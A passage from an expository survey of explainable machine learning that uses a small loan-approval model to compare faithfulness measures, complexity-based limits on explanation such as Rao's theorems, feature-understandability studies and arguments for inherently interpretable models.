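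The 2022 survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* adds that, as a result, a feature appears in some guaranteeing set if and only if it appears in some flipping set. The two kinds of explanation therefore draw on the same features overall, but can group them differently. The tests don't conflict for Carla, who qualifies by only one route. Her income and debt guarantee her approval, and reversing them gets her denied.

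*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) finds a similar limit on the disagreement when the tests average over missing features and allow small errors. A set of features is sufficient if the average output with only that set known is close to the real output. It is necessary if the average output with only the other features known is close to the average with no features known. A sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap if the real output is far enough from the average with no features known, and if adding features to the sufficient set always keeps it sufficient. If they had no features in common, removing the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set in place, so the average output would have to be close to both the real output and the average with no features known, which are too far apart for that.

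A single feature can also be more necessary than sufficient for an outcome, or the reverse. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) measures the two properties with probabilities from the theory of causation. Of the six applicants with high debt whom the model denies, three would get a loan if their debt were low, so low debt is a sufficient cause of approval with probability 50%. Of the five applicants with low debt whom the model approves, three would lose the loan if their debt were high, so low debt is a necessary cause of approval with probability 60%.

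An explanation can be shorter if it doesn't have to guarantee the model's output. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) studies sets of features that determine the output with at least a chosen probability. If 60% is enough in Ben's case, the lender can cite his income alone, since 5 of the 8 applicants with high incomes get loans.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

None of these tests involves asking people whether an explanation seems right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that tests of accuracy should not rely on such judgments. They distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, by which they mean accuracy about the model's reasoning process. For example, a program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will tend to produce plausible text that may not describe the model. If a judge relies on an explanation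 of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

They argue against human ratings on the grounds that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. The loan model is an exception because we can read it, which also makes it useful for checking whether the tests work. They also object to comparing explanations with reasons that people have marked as correct, because a model may have reached its output, right or wrong, for other reasons.

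Measuring whether people make better decisions with an explanation does not show whether the explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the highlights that look sensible and make better decisions, even though every highlight is a false account of how the model works.

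Sun's thesis shows that the two criteria can conflict in practice. Sun compared three kinds of highlighting: single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but there was a tradeoff between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotators' highlights.

Tests that leave people out still rest on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three behind the existing ones:

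- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Agreement rates rely on this.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers use this to reject methods whose explanations change when the input and output barely do.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Tests that remove features from a highlighted list rely on this.

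The first assumption fails for a lender that stores its 16 decisions in a table and looks up each applicant. The table agrees with the loan rule every time, but looking up a row is a different process from checking two routes. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates behavioural faithfulness, which requires matching outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps in the explanation to match the model's internal steps. The points rule has the same problem. It predicts 14 of the 16 decisions, more than the brochure rule, but the model never counts points.

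The third assumption fails because debt matters to the loan model only in combination with income. This interaction causes the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness over Ben, which could not arise if features contributed independently. Suppose each feature adds a fixed amount to the score and removing it subtracts that amount. Then sufficiency is the total amount added by the features left out of the explanation, and comprehensiveness is the total added by the features in it. The two always add up to the same number, so any change to the list of features that improves one improves the other.

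Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation that simplifies a model loses information, so there is always an input on which it fails. It would be more useful to know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. The brochure rule, for instance, matches the model exactly for applicants with a past default but poorly for those with stable jobs and clean records.

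### When every measure picks a different winner

Ben's case is an example of a wider problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines two measures as "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model score and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. The paper proves that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, are all rank-non-equivalent to one another.

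Infidelity applies to explanations that give each feature a number. The numbers predict how much the score will change when someone alters the input, and infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions:

infidelity = average of (predicted change in score − actual change in score)²

Their proof uses a made-up model with four yes/no features. With all four switched on, the score is 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give the features different numbers, and the tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest numbers in each.

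| Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation in the top row predicts every single-feature change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But with only features 1 and 2 switched on, the model's score is 1 out of 20, so the same explanation ranks last on sufficiency. A different explanation ranks first on each measure. The model's behavior isn't strange, since switching a feature on never lowers its score. The example proves that such reversals can happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen with real models.

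To find the source of the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in a common form. Each measure involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They argue that the measures differ because "faithful" leaves these choices open, not because some are poor measures of the same quantity. A list of features can mean "the output depends on these" or "these are enough to produce the output", and there is no definite claim to test until someone decides which it means.

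They advise choosing a measure that suits the explanation's purpose and publishing the choice with the reasons for it. Those reasons can come from the question the explanation answers, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves.

US lenders that deny credit must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their method divides the difference in score among factors, using a technique related to SHAP, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender denied the applicant rather than approving them. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its worked example uses a profile at the favourable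 75th percentile on every factor.

How to treat interactions is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either of the named factors. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, an applicant reading the notice would have no reason to check it.

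Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one changes nothing, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open, but a lender that adopts the splitting method would have to explain why it suits a notice meant to help people correct their records.

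### Counting parts and measuring length

A computer can calculate all of these accuracy measures without involving a reader. Researchers often treat comprehensibility the same way, by counting features, rules, concepts or the levels of a decision tree. These counts are easy to compute, but they depend on the format. For example, we can write the four-feature loan model as two rules, a decision tree with seven endpoints, or a table with 16 rows, and all three describe exactly the same behaviour.

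In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". A chunk might be a raw feature, a broader category such as "neurological disorder", or a typical example. A typical example can hold far more information than a feature, so an explanation with five examples may be harder to understand than one with five features. They suggest that how the chunks are organised, how they combine and whether they involve uncertainty may matter as well as their number.

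Description length is the number of bits needed to write an explanation down, so it can be used to compare explanations in different formats. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce the explanation, is the idealised version. Gauderis and colleagues measure accuracy in bits too, by counting the extra bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the model. Identifying one of 16 applicants takes four bits, so correcting the brochure rule by listing its three exceptions takes 12 bits, while correcting the points rule takes eight.

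However, a short description can be hard to understand. Suppose the lender defines Z as the number of routes by which an applicant qualifies. The lender's rule becomes "approve if Z is at least 1". This is shorter than the original rule, but it doesn't help anyone who doesn't know what Z is.

Gauderis and colleagues deal with this by splitting the complexity of an explanation into two parts. The first is the length of the description of the model's components and their connections, which depends only on the model. The second is the complexity of relating those components to concepts the reader already has. Compressing the description makes the explanation simpler overall only if it reduces the first part by at least as much as it increases the second.

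The effort needed to relate components to concepts is hard to calculate, so most research, including theirs, focuses on shortening the description. They can guarantee that this helps only if the coding scheme gives shorter codes to descriptions that are easier to interpret, and someone still has to find out which descriptions those are. They also acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, so these measures model human readers poorly.

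### Unfamiliar terms

Researchers can find out which terms people understand by asking them. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a lender that rejects an applicant because "income" and "character" were too low. The explanation has only two features, but an applicant may not know what "character" means or how it was measured.

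Their questionnaire covers what a feature means and why it might affect the outcome. They developed it with 1,440 participants, each of whom rated three of nine features from hiring, medicine and lending. The final version has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones. People rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The questionnaire measures how well people think they understand a feature, which may differ from how well they actually understand it.

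*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with 54 respondents in which people rated "hearing (left)" the hardest feature to understand in a set of medical data, harder than abbreviations such as ALT or GTP. The researchers suspect that respondents did not know the measurement scale. Even a feature with an everyday name may therefore need explaining if readers don't know what its values mean.

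In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, the same team (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether more familiar features make better explanations. They trained pairs of models on two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about smoking. In each pair, one model used the five most informative features, and the other used the five that people had rated most understandable out of the eight or nine most informative. For smoking, this replaced GTP and serum creatinine with age and weight.

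The models' balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate over both classes, differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in each dataset. Sixty people then compared explanations side by side and picked the one they understood better. The estimated chance that they picked the explanation with more familiar features was about 65% for the phone data and 72% for the medical data. All the explanations used five features, so they would have been rated equally easy to understand if judged by the number of features.

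A separate group of 59 people rated the explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The more familiar versions scored 1.03 points higher for the phone data and 0.08 higher for the medical data, and neither difference was statistically significant. The preference in the side-by-side test is good evidence that vocabulary affects how understandable an explanation feels, but the study didn't test whether participants understood the explanations correctly. It also changed the models as well as the wording, so it doesn't show how to explain a model that depends on GTP.

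### Testing what readers can do

A test of simulatability replaces people's opinion of their understanding with a task. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one. The forward score is a simple proportion:

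simulatability = (inputs on which the person's prediction matches the model's output) ÷ (inputs shown)

People may guess well from general knowledge, so researchers can measure what the explanation contributed by subtracting the score people get without it. Someone who knew nothing about the loan model and predicted "denied" every time would score 9 out of 16.

Simulatability scores depend on both the accuracy and the comprehensibility of an explanation. A careful reader of the points rule would score 14 out of 16, because the rule is wrong about two applicants. A reader who had the exact loan rule but misapplied it three times would score 13. The less accurate explanation would score higher, and the scores alone would not show whether the errors came from the rule or from the reader's use of it. To separate accuracy from comprehensibility, researchers can also check the reader's answers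 against what the explanation implies. The reader of the points rule would score 16 out of 16 on that check.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort all such evaluations into three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the help of explanations. The natural comparison is with how well explanations written by other people help them.
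- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people on a simplified task. Tests of simulatability and side-by-side choices belong here, and laypeople can take part, which makes the experiments larger and cheaper.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people, only a stand-in for comprehensibility such as the depth of a tree.

They recommend the last level mainly when experiments with people have already shown that a type of explanation is understandable, or when such experiments would be premature or unethical. A claim should also match the level of its evidence. For example, a researcher who has shortened a decision tree should not claim that the shorter tree helps doctors without an experiment that shows it.

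Even the most realistic level of evaluation can miss an inaccurate explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the punctuation marks shows. Doctors might make better diagnoses with an explanation that misdescribes the model. A successful trial would show that the explanation was useful, but researchers would still need to test its accuracy separately.

### The explanation and its reader

Feature counts and description lengths measure only the explanation, but comprehensibility also depends on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental disorders and so process them as one chunk, while another reader would process them as two. Experts may also prefer a somewhat larger explanation that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. Gauderis and colleagues say that an explanation's complexity depends on the reader's goals,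 prior beliefs and ability to compute.

Rossberg and colleagues also found differences between people in their experiments on vocabulary. When participants chose between two explanations, most preferred the familiar features, but some tended to prefer the technical ones. Consistent differences between participants accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their choices.

Researchers can average ratings across a group of readers, as the understandability scale does, but the average may not describe any of them. Suppose an explanation that mentions GTP gets 5 out of 5 from clinicians and 1 from patients, while a vaguer explanation gets 3 from both groups. With equal numbers of clinicians and patients, each explanation averages 3, although every clinician would be better off with the technical one and every patient with the vaguer one.

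## The tradeoff written as an objective, and its proved limits

A program that generates explanations needs a rule for choosing between a short, rough explanation and a long, exact one. It usually scores each candidate for inaccuracy and complexity, adds the two scores, and picks the candidate with the lowest total. This formulation also lets researchers prove limits on how accurate an explanation of a given length can be.

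### LIME's objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME's explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = the g in G with the lowest value of L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

- f is the model. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability that x belongs to the class in question, or simply 1 or 0.
- G is a family of models that people may be able to read, such as weighted sums or decision trees, and g is one member of it.
- πx(z) measures how close another input z is to x.
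- L(f, g, πx) is the disagreement between f and g in the neighbourhood of x.
- Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features with non-zero weight.
- ξ(x) is the winning explanation.

The explanation need not use the same features as the model. A text classifier may represent words as long lists of numbers, while g only records which words are present. For images, g records the presence of patches of similar pixels. LIME switches off some of these words or patches at random, runs the model on each variation, and computes

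L = sum over all variations of πx(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the present-or-absent version of z. The weight πx(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ controls how fast the weight falls as z gets further from x.

In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of features instead of penalizing each one. They set Ω to zero for explanations with up to K features and to infinity for longer ones. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with lasso, a regression method that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and then fits the weights. Explaining a prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest with 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for Inception, a large image network.

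Some disagreement may remain however large K is. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why. Weighted sums also cannot reproduce the loan model's decisions. Suppose the lender gives points for each good feature and approves anyone who reaches a threshold. Income and debt together must reach the threshold, and so must job and default record, so the four features must total at least twice the threshold. But income and job together must fall short, and so must debt and default record, so the same four must total less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

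The best weighted rule gives two points each for a stable job and a clean record, one each for high income and low debt, and approves anyone with at least four points. It agrees with the model on 15 of the 16 applicants but denies Carla, whom the model approves and whose only good features are her income and debt. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful each explanation is and showing the user the estimate.

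### The loan model's curve

Now let G contain every possible rule, and weight all 16 applicants equally instead of favouring those close to Ana. We can then find the best explanation for each number of features. If we add a penalty of 1 (a sixteenth of total disagreement) for each applicant the explanation gets wrong, and a penalty for each feature it uses, we can also find the explanation with the lowest total penalty.

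| Features used | Best rule | Agrees on | Cost at price 1 | Cost at price 1.75 | Cost at price 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Deny everyone | 9 | 7 | 7 | **7** |
| 1 | Approve high earners | 11 | 6 | 6.75 | 7.5 |
| 2 | Approve high income with low debt | 13 | 5 | **6.5** | 8 |
| 3 | No better than with two | 13 | 6 | 8.25 | 10.5 |
| 4 | The full rule | 16 | **4** | 7 | 10 |

"It approves high earners" is right about 11 applicants but wrong about Ana, whom the model denies despite her high income. A rule based on any other single feature is also right about 11. "It approves people with low debt" happens to be right about Ana, but the agreement rate gives no reason to prefer it.

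Adding a third feature to the two-feature rule doesn't improve its accuracy, because the job route needs both job and default record. Suppose we add only job. Of the applicants who have a stable job but don't qualify through income and debt, half have a past default and half don't. Without the default record, any guess about this group is wrong half the time.

The full rule scores best when the penalty per feature is below 1.5, and the two-feature rule scores best between 1.5 and 2. Above 2, giving no explanation scores best, which leaves the reader to assume that the model denies everyone. The one-feature rule is never the sole best option because the first feature removes two errors and the second removes two more, so any penalty low enough to justify adding the first also justifies adding the second. At a penalty of exactly 2, using zero, one or two features gives the same score.

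A penalty per feature can therefore give different results from LIME's cap on features. If the lender's brochure has room for only one feature, a cap of one produces a one-feature rule, but no penalty reliably does. On a graph of errors against features, a penalty skips any explanation that lies on or above a straight line between a shorter one and a longer one. Varying the cap instead gives the whole curve, which Gilpin and colleagues recommend drawing. The right penalty depends on how much effort each feature takes the reader to understand, which we can't work out from the loan model.

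### Explanation as compression

Compressing a photograph involves a similar choice, because a smaller file usually reproduces the picture less exactly. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, studies the shortest description that keeps the error, or distortion, within a limit. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, apply it to single outputs. They keep a set S of the input's features, fill in the others at random, and define

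D(S) = average of ½ × (original score − score after filling in)²

R(ε) = size of the smallest S with D(S) no greater than ε

If we keep none of Ana's features, we get a random applicant, who has a 7 in 16 chance of approval. The distortion is half that, about 0.22. If we keep her high debt, the model approves two of the eight possible applicants, and the distortion falls to 0.125. If we keep both her debt and her default, the model can't approve the applicant by either route, and the distortion is zero. So two features fully explain Ana's denial, although explaining the whole model exactly takes four.

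LIME minimises the error of an explanation of fixed length, whereas R(ε) is the minimum length for a fixed error. For practical use, Macdonald and colleagues instead minimise a penalised sum, in which each feature gets a relevance between 0 and 1 and the total relevance, multiplied by a weight, is added to the distortion. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) presents a version for any model, in which the explanation can use whatever components suit the question.

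They needed this approximation because finding the smallest set is extremely hard in general. For models with yes/no features, they show that the problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe to be much harder than NP. Approximating the answer is also hard. Listing all d features of a model gives a set at most d times too long, and unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a factor of d^0.99 for every model. A model may therefore have a short, accurate explanation that nobody can find. These are worst-case results, however, and their own approximate method outperformed established ones on two image datasets, especially when the explanations were short.

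### Rao's theorems

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity instead of feature counts, which vary with an explanation's format. The Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

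Rao counts an explanation as simple enough to understand if its complexity is at most k, where k represents what the reader can take in. At most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions meet this condition, because there are only that many programs of k bits or fewer. Two functions then describe the tradeoff for a model f:

ε_f(k) = the lowest error of any explanation with complexity at most k

κ_f(δ) = the lowest complexity of any explanation with error at most δ

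The error can be an average over inputs or the largest error on any input. Rao proves that ε_f(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ_f(δ), a relationship called duality. The two functions therefore describe the same curve, with ε_f giving the smallest error for a given length and κ_f the shortest length that keeps the error within a given limit. We can check this on the loan model by counting features instead of bits, and applicants the rule gets wrong instead of average error. The best two-feature rule makes three errors, so ε(2) = 3. Two is the fewest features that keep the errors to three, so κ(3) = 2. A lender that tolerates only two errors needs all four features, so κ(2) = 4.

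The complexity gap theorem states that if an explanation g is simpler than the model f by more than a certain constant, there is at least one input on which they differ. The proof is short:

1. Suppose g and f agree on every input. Then they are the same function.
2. The shortest program for g therefore also computes f, so K(f) is no greater than K(g).
3. But we assumed that g is simpler than f, which is a contradiction.

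The proof works without the constant. If error means the worst error on any input, it also follows that κ_f(0) = K(f), so a perfect explanation of the whole model is at least as complex as the model.

Here "the model" means the function a network computes, not the network itself. If a network with 50 million parameters had learned the loan rule exactly, the model would be only as complex as the rule. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short, perfect explanation of a very large network.

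### What the gap theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a simpler explanation is wrong on at least one input, but not that it is wrong on many inputs or on any that matter. Suppose the lender adds an exception to the loan model that denies any application with one particular 1,000-digit reference number, chosen at random. Storing that number takes about 3,300 bits, so the original rule is thousands of bits simpler than the new model. As an explanation of the new model, the original rule is wrong about at most a handful of possible applications, and the lender may never receive any of them.

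Rao strengthens the theorem with a lower bound on the worst-case error, but for yes/no outputs that error is 1 whether the explanation is wrong about one applicant or a million. Rao also claims that the average error of a simpler explanation must be above zero, but this is false if some inputs never occur. For example, if nobody uses the special reference number, the original rule has an average error of zero.

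For some functions, any short explanation must make many errors. One example is a function whose output for each combination of n yes/no features was decided by a coin flip. A table of all its outputs takes 2^n bits. Rao's proof shows that, almost certainly, any explanation up to about 18% of the table's length is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but an explanation could copy 60% of the table and answer "no" for the rest. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all inputs. The proved result is also about random functions, and a model that has learned real patterns is not a random function.

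Kolmogorov complexity is also hard to use in practice because no program can calculate it for every function, but compression can estimate it. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) simplifies the weights of neural networks within an allowed distortion and then compresses them. The more distortion it allows, the lower the estimated complexity. The paper draws on Vereshchagin and Vitányi, who extended rate-distortion theory to individual objects and their shortest programs in 2004. Rao applied similar ideas to explanations two decades later.

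Even if we could calculate Kolmogorov complexity, it would not measure how hard an explanation is for a person to understand. A short rule such as "approve if Z is at least 1" can confuse a reader. A list of 1,000 approved customers takes a much longer program, but anyone can look for their own name on it.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, avoid part of this problem. They assume only that an explanation must be short to be understandable, not that every short explanation is understandable. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that

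average surprise + average explanation length ≥ average complexity of the right output

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right output, so a good model has low surprise. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. Here, a completely faithful explanation lets a computer recover the model's probabilities for that input. With those probabilities, the computer can decode the right output from a message about as many bits long as the model's surprise. The explanation and the message together form a program that produces the output from the input, so their combined length can't be less than the output's complexity.

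This result applies to explanations of single outputs, which Rao's gap theorem does not cover. But the right output for a loan application is yes or no, about one bit, so the inequality puts no useful limit on how short Ana's explanation can be. The inequality matters when the output is long, such as an essay. Even then, it only requires the explanation to contain enough information to reproduce the essay, which is probably not what someone who asks why a chatbot wrote it wants. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

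### Smooth models and small neighbourhoods

Rao also studies models whose output changes gradually, such as a risk score that changes by at most L when the inputs move a distance of 1. Suppose the model has d inputs, each between 0 and 1. We can divide the input space into a grid of boxes and describe the model by its score at the centre of each box. The number of boxes needed to keep every error below δ grows roughly as (L/δ)^d. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, a model with one input needs 5 boxes, one with four inputs needs 10,000, and one with ten inputs needs about a trillion.

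The grid shows that a description whose length grows exponentially with the number of inputs is enough, but not that one this long is necessary. For example, a score that averages ten inputs is also smooth, and "take the average" describes it exactly. Rao concludes that exponential growth is unavoidable, but the lower bound meant to prove this requires only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits when rearranged, or roughly 33 bits for ten inputs.

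A counting argument shows that the length of an accurate explanation grows exponentially for the hardest smooth models. A smooth model can have a bump in every box of a coarser grid, with each bump pointing either up or down. If the bumps are taller than δ, no explanation can be within δ of two different patterns, so each pattern needs its own explanation. With B boxes there are 2^B patterns, so most of them need explanations of close to B bits or more, and B grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Other smooth models can be explained accurately in one line.

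The task is also easier when the inputs that actually occur lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. Rao shows that the exponent is then the dimension of that surface. For example, a model with 1,000 inputs whose data lie near a 10-dimensional surface has an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000.

Local explanations have an advantage too, because for a given complexity, the best ones are on average at least as accurate as the best global explanation, which can itself be used locally. For example, the rule "Approve if low debt or no past default" is correct for Ana and the four applicants who each differ from her in one feature. It is correct for only 11 of all 16 applicants, while the lender's brochure rule, which also uses two features, is correct for 13.

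Rao also claims that the complexity of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. This holds for tiny neighbourhoods, where the score barely changes and a single number describes it, but that number would tell Ana only that people almost identical to her get almost the same score. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof uses a program that looks up the score for each small region but doesn't count the bits needed to store those scores. An explanation's accuracy near Ana also doesn't determine how much it reveals about the rest of the model, which separate theorems address.

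### How much detail a formula needs

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, measured how detailed a description has to be before it conveys a whole model. Their models were short formulas that a program had fitted to data. One language model described a formula in words, and a second tried to reconstruct it from the description alone. The researchers then compared the two formulas on 200 inputs. If the formulas differed on any input by more than 2% of the standard deviation of the target data, the researchers asked for a new description at the next of five levels of detail. Descriptions at the lowest level were meant to give an overall trend, and those at the highest a full account of every term.

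Like the rate-distortion approach, this procedure fixes the allowed error and searches for the simplest explanation within it. But Macdonald and colleagues look for the features that determine one output, while Mayrhuber and colleagues want the text to convey the entire formula.

The procedure found a faithful description in 84% of 250 runs. About 63% of the successful runs stopped at the second-lowest level of detail, where the description states each term and the direction of its effect. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28, so formula size accounted for about 8% of the variation. In four of the five datasets, the level varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas.

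The weak correlation is not good evidence that complex models have simple explanations. The formulas had only 3 to 17 parts, and the 16% of runs that failed have no level. The dataset with some of the largest formulas also had the lowest success rate, 62%. The levels are also instructions to the language model, not measured lengths. An instruction to state the direction of each effect doesn't require coefficients, but the second model could hardly have recovered many of the formulas so precisely without them. Some descriptions therefore probably contained more detail than their level required.

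The experiment also had no human readers. Both language models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Mayrhuber and colleagues leave tests with human experts to future work. On one dataset the formulas fitted the data poorly, but the explanations in 90% of runs still described the formulas faithfully, which shows that an explanation can be accurate when the model it explains is not.

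### The regulatory claim

Rao applies the theorems to law. If a regulator requires explanations with complexity at most k and error at most δ, it follows directly from the definitions that no explanation can comply when k is less than κ_f(δ). Rao then argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. If capabilities are unrestricted, a model's complexity may exceed any human limit, and every understandable explanation will then be wrong on some input.

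Rao's proof also needs the error to be more than negligible, and Rao argues that it will be once the model is complex enough. But the lower bound on the error is the smallest possible difference between the model's output and some other output, and that difference doesn't grow with complexity. For a risk score that moves in steps of 0.001, the bound could be as low as 0.001. For yes/no decisions the bound is 1, but only because it applies to the worst-case error. A regulator that cared about average error might accept the simple rule for the lender with the special reference number.

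The proof also treats capability as if it were complexity. A short program can multiply numbers of any length, so it is far more capable than a person at that task, yet it is still easy to describe.

Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be contradictory because it requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But users can sometimes interpret an output without an explanation of the whole model. For example, Ana's debt and default fully determine her denial, and a lender can tell her so in one sentence.

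Rao's practical advice is more convincing than the impossibility claim. Rao advises regulators to state the acceptable length and error of an explanation for each purpose, and to check that explanations meeting both limits exist. If none exist, Rao suggests accepting more error, accepting that people won't fully understand the explanation, or restricting the complexity of the models.

### Building models simple enough to show whole

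Restricting the model's complexity avoids the gap theorem, because a simple enough model can serve as its own explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, which are models people can't read.

The argument that a readable model need not be much less accurate rests on the "Rashomon set", the set of all models that predict almost as well as the best one on a given dataset. When this set contains many different models, Rudin argues, at least one of them is probably readable. For example, if all of the lender's past applicants had a default on record, the brochure rule would have made the same predictions as the full rule, and the lender could have used the shorter one.

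This is only an argument about what is likely. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) offers a rule of thumb for checking it: if several very different kinds of model perform about equally well after training, the set is probably large. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, argues that because researchers can now find the Rashomon set, there is often no excuse for continuing to use black boxes.

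Other researchers expect simpler models to predict less well. Rossberg and colleagues call the tradeoff contentious and report that its critics think it seldom appears in practice, largely because interpretability has no objective measure.

Some recent evidence supports Rudin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each feature and can also include terms for pairs of features, did best overall. Another method, which searches for the best small decision tree, produced much smaller trees than ordinary methods do. These trees predicted only slightly worse, though they took about 100 times as long to train. But adding squares and products of features to a linear model, which makes it harder to read, improved its predictions in some settings.

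That study includes no black-box models, but it cites work by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the tradeoff. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be readable and compares it with black-box models. The network beat other readable models on nearly all the datasets and matched XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on two.

The best black boxes have improved since then. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the October 2026 results of BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets. The leading methods are "tabular foundation models", neural networks pretrained on many tables and then applied to new ones. The benchmark reports each method's average gap to the best method on each dataset, so lower is better.

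| Method | Gap when predicting categories | Gap when predicting numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular, the leading foundation model | 10% | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 23% | 10% |
| Linear model, tuned | 32% | 25% |

These figures weaken one version of Rudin's argument. Rudin suggests measuring the Rashomon set against boosted decision trees, the family that includes XGBoost, but a readable model that ties with XGBoost may now be well behind the leaders. Still, the averages hide datasets on which a simple model does very well. In classification, tuned linear models had about the same average rank as tuned random forests but a better harmonic-mean rank, which gives more weight to top finishes.

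The benchmark's 41 methods include no explainable boosting machines or single decision trees, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. A direct test would compare both with the 2026 foundation models on the same datasets. It would also have to measure the size of the winning models, since few people could follow a sum of 500 curves, even though it belongs to a readable family.

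Requiring a simpler model can also disadvantage particular people. If the lender restricted itself to a points system, the closest match to its loan rule would deny Carla and treat everyone else as before. This would make its predictions worse only if Carla would have repaid. An explainable boosting machine could avoid the problem by including one term for income and debt together and another for job and default record together.

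The case for simple models is weakest for tasks such as writing text. Suzuki and Wang point out that programs could not generate text well until large language models arrived, which they take as a reason to doubt that a short program could do so.

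## What a local explanation reveals about a complex model

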